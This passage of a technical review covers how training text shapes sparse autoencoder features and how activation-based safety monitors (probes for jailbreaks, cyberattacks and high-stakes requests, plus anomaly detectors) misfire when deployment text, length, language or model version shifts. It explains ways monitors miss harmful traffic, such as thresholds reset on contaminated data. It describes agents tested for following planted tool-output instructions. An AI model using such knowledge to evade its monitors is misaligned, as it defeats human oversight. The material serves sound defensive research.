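How to add the new text also matters. An experiment with Gemma 2B used 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks from each of several school and college subjects and compared three methods:

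| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue training a general SAE on the textbooks | Good reconstruction, but almost the same features as before |
| Train a new, small SAE on the textbooks | Good reconstruction, with features less specific to the subject |
| Train a small SAE on what the general SAE fails to reconstruct | Slightly worse reconstruction, but rarer and more specific features |

With the third method, one feature responded to associativity in math textbooks but never fired on the sample of ordinary web text. Its activations on that sample were all zero, so they couldn't be used to compute a scale. Normalizing the features of a specialized SAE therefore also requires specialized reference text.

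Training on broader text also has drawbacks. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes choosing LMSYS-Chat-1M for a chat product. Features from web text transferred less well, perhaps because many important features of a chat model fire on special tokens that web text doesn't contain. Mixing chat with web text produced more diverse features, but also many more that fired rarely or never. Goodfire attributes this to spreading a fixed amount of training data over more subjects, which leaves fewer examples for each feature.

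Even the choice of tokens within one corpus changes an SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on random tokens with SAEs trained on tokens chosen to have vectors far apart. In Gemma-2-2B, the second method favored long vectors, averaging 19% to 29% above normal length. Across all models, SAEs trained this way had better explanation scores in 79% of comparisons, but they generally reconstructed the model's vectors less well. A better explanation score is therefore not evidence that an SAE covers typical text better.

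### Is it the data or the random seed?

A concept can also lack a feature by chance. SAE training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical text in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their output directions did too. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

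A feature without a counterpart in another SAE can still be meaningful. One such feature, in an SAE for Pythia-160M, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation has a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words. Someone with only the other SAE might wrongly conclude that the training text had too few legal citations to produce such a feature.

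The 30% figure is not typical of all SAEs:

| Model | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two SAEs |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two SAEs |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | A feature reappears in 75% of other SAEs on average |
| Pythia-70M, 64 active per token | 8,192 | 64% found in all three SAEs |
| Pythia-70M, 256 active per token | 8,192 | 3% found in all three SAEs |

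The GPT-2 result comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 SAEs for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The last two results come from Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Both groups compared only output directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose used. Paulo and Belrose also found that sharing falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training.

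Rare features are more likely to depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost never reappear under other seeds fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always do. Removing the seed-dependent features also harms the reconstruction much less, even after adjusting for how often they fire. But as a group, these features span nearly the same set of directions in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to capture the same information and divide it into features differently. A missing feature is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than a poor reconstruction by the whole dictionary.

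*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of random seed and training data, using SAEs with 12,288 features for GPT-2-small. It counts a feature in one SAE as matched if the other SAE has a feature with a similar enough output direction.

| What changes | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | 55–56% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
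| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories contains simple synthetic stories, so a large difference from web text is unsurprising. But even an SAE trained on the Pile and one trained on RedPajama, both broad text collections, had only about half as many matches as SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. This suggests that the data matters more than the seed, at least for this small model. The study used few seeds, and low overlap doesn't show which concepts are missing.

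The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Two of the three matched pairs they show as examples have the same index in both dictionaries, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, the low overlap comes from the difference in training data.

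Training several SAEs on the same text can help show whether a concept lacks a suitable feature because of the training data or because of chance variation between runs. If a suitable feature appears in 30% of runs, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five runs will have it. If the feature appears in none of many runs but appears regularly after the researcher adds relevant text, the original data was probably the problem.

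### What the open releases train on

Few users train their own SAEs, so their coverage depends on what the large public collections used.

| Release | Models | Training text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Text like that used to train Gemma 3 | Yes, in versions for the chat models |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Qwen's own pretraining data | No separate chat dataset |
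| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | 110 million tokens of code per layer | None listed |

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the general SAEs on conversations. The user prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open dataset, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. This puts chat formatting and refusals in the training text. But the extra training may not create many new features, since continued training on textbooks left the features of the Gemma 2B SAE almost unchanged. Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs with up to a million features, which should cover rarer concepts than the smaller ones.

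*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers six base models and one chat model, and trains all of its SAEs on pretraining data, including those for the chat model. The SAEs may still handle chat well if that data contains as much conversation as Galichin and colleagues believe earlier Qwen models were trained on, but the data mixture isn't public.

Neither Gemma Scope 2 nor Qwen-Scope lists transcripts of AI agents as a source of training text. These transcripts contain tool calls, error messages and long sequences of actions, which may be rare in ordinary chats and web pages. The code in pretraining data covers some of this material, as does *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent release trained only on code. According to its documentation, the main version, which was trained on more code than an earlier checkpoint, reconstructs the model's "thinking" text less accurately. Agents produce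 both code and thinking text, so an SAE that has improved on one may have become less reliable on the other.

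## What happens to a monitor when deployment text differs from the reference?

Even a feature that represents its concept well makes a poor monitor if its alarm threshold was set on the wrong text. The monitors discussed here detect one known concept, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, rather than flagging anything unusual. Some use a single SAE feature, and others use a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations whose weights are learned from labeled examples. The monitor scores each conversation and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold. Operators usually set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on harmless reference text, so their chosen false-alarm rate holds only for traffic similar to that text.

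### A worked example

Suppose a monitor flags 1 in 10,000 harmless reference conversations, or 100 per million, and also catches 8 harmful conversations per million. Then 8 of its 108 alarms are real, or about 7%.

The company then launches a coding agent, and 20% of traffic becomes agent transcripts. These contain error messages, shell commands and security warnings, and the alarm fires on 1 in 200 of them. The false alarms per million conversations are now

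0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,080.

That is about eleven times as many as before. If the monitor still catches 8 harmful conversations per million, only 0.7% of alarms are real. Someone who reviews 100 alarms a day would go from seeing seven real cases a day to fewer than one, even though the monitor and its threshold haven't changed.

A small shift in scores is enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1 in 10,000 on chats to 1 in 200 on agent transcripts. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the 1-in-10,000 threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean and a 1-in-200 threshold is 2.58 above it, so agent transcripts only need to score 1.14 standard deviations higher than chats on average.

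### When the reference contains too much of the target

The opposite error makes a monitor raise few alarms and miss harmful requests. Suppose a feature responds to malware and is zero in all other conversations. The share of harmless conversations about malware that score above *v* is e^(−v/2), and harmful requests score between 6 and 12.

| Reference text | Share about malware | 1-in-10,000 threshold | Harmful requests caught |
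|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.1% | 4.6 | All |
| Chats from a security company | 10% | 13.8 | None |

The security company's chats are all harmless, and the threshold produces the intended rate of false alarms on them. But they discuss malware so often that high scores are common, so the threshold has to be very high. On general chat, a monitor with this threshold would raise almost no alarms, and an operator could easily conclude that there was little harmful use to detect.

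### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far off thresholds are when the text changes. They trained a linear probe to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training) on each of four chat models, using 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages. The last two columns below give the average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks, first with the Dolly threshold and then with one reset on ToxicChat.

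| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe raised two to five times as many false alarms as intended. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but every rate in the table is higher. This is partly because the probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts. The probe had learned to give such prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

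The detection rates in the fourth column were high partly because the threshold was too low, which catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to between 2.8% and 5%, and detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the probe caught between 19% and 42% of attacks.

A mismatched reference can also make a monitor flag too little. HiddenDetect is another detector that reads a model's internal vectors. On Mistral-7B, its Dolly threshold gave a false alarm rate of only 2.6% on ToxicChat and detected 3.7% of attacks. Resetting the threshold raised detection to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

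An average error rate over broad traffic can hide a high error rate on one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous weapons questions wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. These classifiers read text instead of activations, but a probe's threshold could fail on specialist questions in the same way.

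### Longer prompts

The most detailed account of probes in a commercial product is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations, but the tests included prompts filled with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

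They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, because almost all real traffic is harmless. The probes differ mainly in how they combine token scores into one score for the prompt:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
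|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of a linear score | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Weighted average over the prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The five probes look similar on short prompts, but averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal. A 200-token request that scores 5 points above the surrounding text raises the mean over 900,000 tokens by only about 0.001, so the prompt's score stays below any threshold that suits short prompts.

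Taking a maximum causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If a harmless stretch of 1,000 tokens has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and stretches are independent, a prompt with 900 of them has a 59% chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for further tests because it keeps both errors low. A single threshold can therefore work for prompts of very different lengths, but only with a suitable rule for combining token scores.

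### Agents and tool output

Agents add another kind of repetition, because one task can involve many separate attempts or model calls. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a false-alarm rate of *p* per call becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

for a task with *n* independent calls. At 5% per call, a harmless task with ten calls has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with twenty calls has a 64% chance. A threshold set on single messages therefore says little about how many tasks a monitor will interrupt.

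Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which tool output contains planted instructions. A probe read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after the tool output and predicted whether the model would follow the instructions. The agent attempted each task up to ten times, and a task counted as a false alarm if the probe fired on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely.

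Gao used 100 tasks to set a threshold that would keep the false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. The monitor then fired on 14 of 75 new tasks, or 18.7%. If the new tasks resembled the old ones, the chance of it firing on 14 or more would be about 0.2%, so the shift is probably real. A stricter threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, caused no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt.

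The cyber-misuse monitor from Alfano and colleagues avoids one of these problems because its 5% limit applies to whole recorded sessions. They report that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new agent sessions, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. They trained the monitor on over a million labeled passages from agent sessions, so the test text was much closer to the training text than in Gao's experiment.

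### Formats and languages

Changing the wording and layout of text can be enough to raise the false-alarm rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents that compares texts for similarity instead of reading activations. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the guard wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, it also detected only 1 of 19 real problems, down from 11 of 19. The experiment changed templates and formats together, so it can't separate their effects.

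The best evidence on differences in language comes from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which studied a direction in the activations of Qwen3-32B that separates its normal assistant behavior from role-playing. An existing safety method corrects the model's behavior by pushing the activations back whenever their position along this direction falls below a limit, which the method's designers set at the 25th percentile of their English data.

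Yoo and colleagues measured the model's average position in 31 languages while it answered ordinary questions. The average was above the limit in English and below it in the other 30 languages. The method would therefore tend to correct ordinary answers in those 30 languages, even though nothing is wrong with the answers. The average was generally further below the limit in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation 0.83).

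Separate limits might not solve this completely, because the direction also changes with the language. When Yoo and colleagues derived the direction from each language's own text, its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The directions from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains only a small part of the difference.

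### A new version of the model

The deployed model can change while the text stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small chat models, updated the models, and applied the old probes to the new activations. Duan evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and does not depend on a threshold.

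Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, so choosing a new threshold can't reverse these losses.

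A fix that requires no labeled data worked in Duan's tests. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of the model, used the paired activations to fit a map from the new activations back to the old, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Probes for personal information returned to about their original AUROC of 0.855.

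### Is the threshold wrong, or the score?

Resetting a threshold helps only if harmful text still scores higher than harmless text. *SpecGuard* (2026), which uses a different internal signal to detect hidden triggers, found this to be true on four kinds of text. Scores for ordinary inputs varied with the kind of text, but triggered inputs remained distinguishable, so the paper recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic instead of building a new detector.

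*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for detecting malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new ones. A 99-point drop leaves accuracy near zero, which means that almost every prompt fell on the wrong side of the cutoff. This can happen if the new dataset contains only one class and its scores have shifted. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a better cutoff would have helped.

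In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using high-stakes and low-stakes conversations that GPT-4o wrote, such as medical emergencies and dinner plans. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and mental health conversations. The probes ranked high-stakes cases above low-stakes ones well, with an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

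Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes. In a million conversations, the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones, or 43%, and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. Individual words caused some false alarms. The probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

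In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features keep their meaning across different kinds of text, using features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to search the 131,000 features of a Gemma 2 SAE. The best feature was about 80% accurate on questions of the same kind, and a linear probe reached about 90%.

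The SAE features and the probe were both inconsistent on new kinds of question. Some features and the probe did well on equations with missing variables, but the features did badly on yes/no questions and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. The SAE had good features for several of the other datasets in an earlier layer, but the search on reading-comprehension questions had not found them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on new ones. Heindrich and colleagues also cite earlier work on bioweapon classifiers, in which a mismatch in text format could make SAE-based classifiers worse.

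Reading the features' descriptions helps a little. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes removing features from SAE-based classifiers when their descriptions seemed unrelated to the task. Performance on new text improved, but by much less than it had dropped. In at least one case, the feature itself did not carry over to the new text.

The way models store concepts may explain some of these failures. Suppose a token's vector is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃, where each *z* is the strength of a concept and each *d* its direction. A probe with weights *w* then gives the score

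z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + z₃(w · d₃).

A probe for concept 1 should not be affected by concepts 2 and 3. But a model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so some other concepts will affect the probe. Training finds probe weights that work for the combinations of concepts in the training text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but the test combines 1 and 3. SAEs fail to recover the concepts in the new combination, and linear probes fail on such combinations too. A slower method that searches for the best few concepts separately for each input succeeds.

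### Resetting the threshold on recent traffic

If the monitor still ranks deployment texts well, resetting its threshold is the fix that takes the least work. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which are both user traffic, than from Dolly's curated prompts to either, so even another company's user traffic may be a better reference than curated prompts.

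A strict threshold still requires a lot of text. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless conversations. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen limit α only if none of the *m* conversations scored in the top fraction α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao uses this to show that 95% confidence in a 5% limit takes at least 59 conversations. At the same confidence, a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations.

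Thresholds also go out of date. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies monitors that look for suspicious patterns across user accounts. When thresholds were set on early weeks to give a 1% false alarm rate, the monitors flagged 12% of later harmless weeks. Simulating normal traffic by shuffling individual accounts did not help, because shuffling destroys the clusters and trends found in real weeks. The paper recommends calibrating on whole past weeks and comparing each with an earlier reference period.

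The main danger of resetting the threshold on recent traffic is that this traffic may contain the behavior the monitor is supposed to catch. Suppose harmful conversations rise to 500 per million, and the monitor scores all of them above every harmless one. The old threshold would produce about 600 alarms per million, 500 for harmful conversations and about 100 for harmless ones. If the operator resets the threshold to flag 1 in 10,000 recent conversations, at most 100 of the 500 harmful ones raise an alarm. The alarm rate stays at 100 per million, so a chart of daily alarms would look normal.

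Before each reset, it is better to have people review the highest-scoring conversations and remove only those they confirm as harmful from the reference than to remove every flagged conversation. Most flagged conversations are harmless, and removing them lowers the threshold. In a steady stream of harmless traffic, each reset would then add about another 100 false alarms per million.

An older reference period delays the problem, but the harmful conversations eventually enter the reference unless someone has removed them. Operators can also keep a fixed set of known harmful examples and score it after every reset. If the share above the threshold falls, the reset has made the monitor worse at detecting harm, regardless of the number of alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting this share separately for each type of attack, because a good average can hide a type that the monitor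 misses almost entirely.

### Separate references for each type of traffic

Resetting a monitor's single threshold on mixed traffic can weaken the monitor on the traffic where it used to work. The table continues the coding-agent example. We assume that scores are normally distributed, and that harmful chats have the same spread as harmless ones but score 4 standard deviations higher on average.

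| Threshold | False alarms from chats | False alarms from agents | Harmful chats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 1,000 | 61% |
| One threshold, reset on the mixture | 4 | 96 | 33% |
| Separate thresholds | 80 | 20 | 61% |

Resetting the shared threshold brings the total back to 100 false alarms per million conversations, but agent transcripts now cause nearly all of them, and the monitor misses two thirds of harmful chats. Separate thresholds for chats and agent transcripts give the same total without reducing detection in chats. They may still reduce detection in agent transcripts, where the threshold has to rise.

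Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each language, and an operator could do the same for lengths, products and model versions. Separate calibration requires more data. If each of 31 languages needs 30,000 harmless conversations, the total is 930,000, and collecting enough in rare languages may take months. Dividing the traffic further by length and product soon leaves groups too small for a reliable threshold. The operator could then combine groups with similar score distributions, or accept a less strict limit for the small ones.

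### More varied training text

Changing the threshold can't fix a probe that ranks new text badly, but better training data sometimes can. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labeled examples from the new setting improved their probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language-model monitor. Keeping the original synthetic examples in the training data still helped when 256 examples from the new setting were available.

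Kramár and colleagues retrained one of their Gemini probes, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with long prompts included. Its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, while its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from zero to 1.2%. Training cost 22 times as much. But including a type of text in training doesn't guarantee good results on it. The probe they selected was trained on multi-turn conversations and still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks.

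Training on broader data can make a probe worse. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes to detect harmful prompts in English, retrains them on several languages, and tests both versions on prompts that mix languages. Retraining improved results for 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and worsened them for the other 21. The retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.56, so none was much better than guessing.

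Adding examples of one attack can also reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with examples of a single attack family. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the added family fell from 44% to 32%, and average detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%.

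Changing the input may also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations there. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on attack datasets left out of training. The paper compared every attack dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts, so the result shows better handling of new attacks but not of new harmless traffic.

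Companies that use probes in products also add a second check to limit the damage from false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a trial, the full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. An earlier design without probes sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier, because the researchers had set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attack examples.

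With such a system, the rise from 100 to 1,080 false alarms per million would matter much less, because the second classifier would still check only about 0.1% of conversations. But the second classifier doesn't run on harmful conversations that the probe scores below the first threshold, so setting that threshold too high remains a serious problem.

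## Can unusual activations reveal unusual or dangerous inputs?

An anomaly detector compares a model's activations on a new input with a reference distribution and raises an alarm if they differ enough, whatever the reason. It could therefore, in principle, catch an attack that nobody has seen before, while a monitor for cyberattacks can find only what its designers built it to find. Researchers call the general task out-of-distribution detection. They usually test a detector by mixing familiar inputs with inputs from another dataset and checking how well it separates the two.

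### Scoring units one at a time

The simplest detector combines the units' logarithmic percentile scores, for example by taking the highest or adding them up. An activation scores 3 if its unit reaches it on 1 reference token in 1,000.

The highest score is large on almost any token, because in a model with hundreds of thousands of units, some have extreme activations by chance. Adding the scores overcounts units that tend to activate together. If ten chemistry features each reach a 1-in-1,000 activation on the same word, their scores of 3 add up to 30, as if the word were a 1-in-10³⁰ event, although all ten may reach that level together on 1 token in 2,000. The detector can correct for both problems by calculating the same combined score on the reference tokens and checking how often it is at least as high as the new token's.

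However, a token can have an ordinary activation on every unit and still be very unusual, if those activations rarely occur together.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. Let *x* be the vector of activations on a new token, μ the average vector in the reference corpus, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. The squared distance is

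D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two units with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose one unit responds to French vocabulary and the other to French grammar, and that their activations have a correlation of 0.9. Each unit's activation is at least 1.5 standard deviations from its mean on about 13% of tokens, so neither value below is unusual on its own. The last column assumes a normal distribution.

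| Token | z₁ | z₂ | D² | Reference tokens at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 31% |
| One high, one low | 1.5 | −1.5 | 45 | About 2 in 10 billion |

Real activations aren't normally distributed, so it is safer to set the threshold from the distances of actual reference tokens. The method also needs a lot of reference text. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it can't be inverted unless there are more reference vectors than dimensions.

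The length of an activation vector can distort its distance from the mean. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied image classifiers, using a separate mean for each class of image and measuring the distance to the nearest one. In many of these models, longer vectors tended to get larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. A plain black image produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so the detector could accept it as normal.

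To keep vector length from distorting the distances, Müller and Hein scale every vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. With the detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average across 44 models, and only three models did not improve. On one model, the original method failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the normalized version failed none. Length may well distort distances in language models too, because of massive activations, but Müller and Hein tested only image models.

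### Reconstruction error and surprising features

An SAE offers two more signals. The first is its reconstruction error, |x − x̂|². The SAE learned to reconstruct vectors from its training text, so that text serves as the reference. A vector that points in a direction missing from the dictionary has a large error. But the error can be small when familiar features appear in a rare combination. It can also be large on harmless text of a new kind. For example, the Qwen SAE trained on the Pile reconstructed chat less well than the Pile.

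The second signal is which features are active. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signals into what they call an energy score:

F(x) = |x − x̂|² / s + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and pᵢ is its activation density. With natural logarithms, each unit of activation adds 9.6 to the score for a feature with a density of 0.007%, 4.3 for one with a density of 1.277%, and nothing for one that is active half the time. The formula uses raw activations, so a rare feature with typically small activations may add less than a common one with typically large activations.

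It is hard to say what text is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small 25-million-parameter model only on TinyStories, which contains practically no typos. They then added typos to new stories and tested how well several scores separated the altered stories from clean ones. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

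| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy and Mahalanobis scores come from layer 6, the second-to-last of eight. The choice of layer made little difference for the heavily misspelled stories, since any two layers flagged nearly the same stories. With typos in 20% of words, energy and Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so a detector that uses both might do better than either alone.

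A cutoff two standard deviations above the average energy of clean stories flagged 99.8% of the heavily misspelled stories and 2.3% of the clean ones. A 2.3% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a product with millions of users, and heavy misspelling is an extreme shift from clean text.

The difference was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE trained on chat data. Misspelling 80% of the words raised the stories' average energy from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much broader training data, which probably included many typos.

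### SAE features in image models

Two other papers from 2026 use the pattern of active SAE features to detect unfamiliar inputs, but only in image models. Their familiar images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on each of several layers and record the average feature activations for every class. For a new image, they measure the cosine similarity at each layer between its feature activations and the average for its predicted class, then average the similarities across layers. A low score means the image does not look like a typical member of its predicted class.

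On a vision transformer, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.924 over eight datasets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods, a version of the Mahalanobis distance. Part of this lead comes from three datasets that look nothing like ordinary photographs: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and COVID scans. On the other five, the method averaged 0.889 and the best alternative averaged 0.875. On ResNet-50, an older type of model, the method's lead over all eight datasets was only 0.896 to 0.893.

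The best layer for detecting unusual inputs depended on what made them unusual. Earlier layers worked best for textures and for ImageNet photographs with added blur or noise, while the final layer worked best for drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. Using several layers instead of only the last one raised the AUROC on every dataset.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, use a single SAE on the vector that summarizes the whole image. They find the features that are most active on average for the predicted class, the top 15% of the dictionary, and convert their activations into shares that add up to 1. If Pᵢ is feature *i*'s share for the new image and Qᵢ is its share for the class, the score is

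Σ Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

Suppose a class has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three features. An image with activations of 12, 6 and 2 has the same shares, so it scores zero, while one with activations of 3, 3 and 3 scores 0.24. Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to resemble the second image, activating many of the same features as the class the model wrongly assigns them to, but more weakly and evenly. A detector that flags only unusually high activations would miss such images.

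The SAE method from Karmacharya and colleagues had the lowest average miss rate in their main comparison on a vision transformer, 41.0% compared with 43.4% for the best of the seven alternatives. They also tested the normalized distance from Müller and Hein on the same five datasets, but didn't include it among those alternatives. Averaging its results gives a miss rate of 39.5% and an AUROC of 0.887, both better than the SAE method's 41.0% and 0.873. The case for using SAEs in these detectors therefore depends more on being able to see which features are unusual than on better detection.

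### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

A model can produce a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to identify such cases from the model's internal activity. As Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the method only needs a signal that the model's reasoning on an input differs from its reasoning on trusted inputs. People can then investigate or discard the case without having to understand all of the model's reasoning or guess what might trigger bad behavior.

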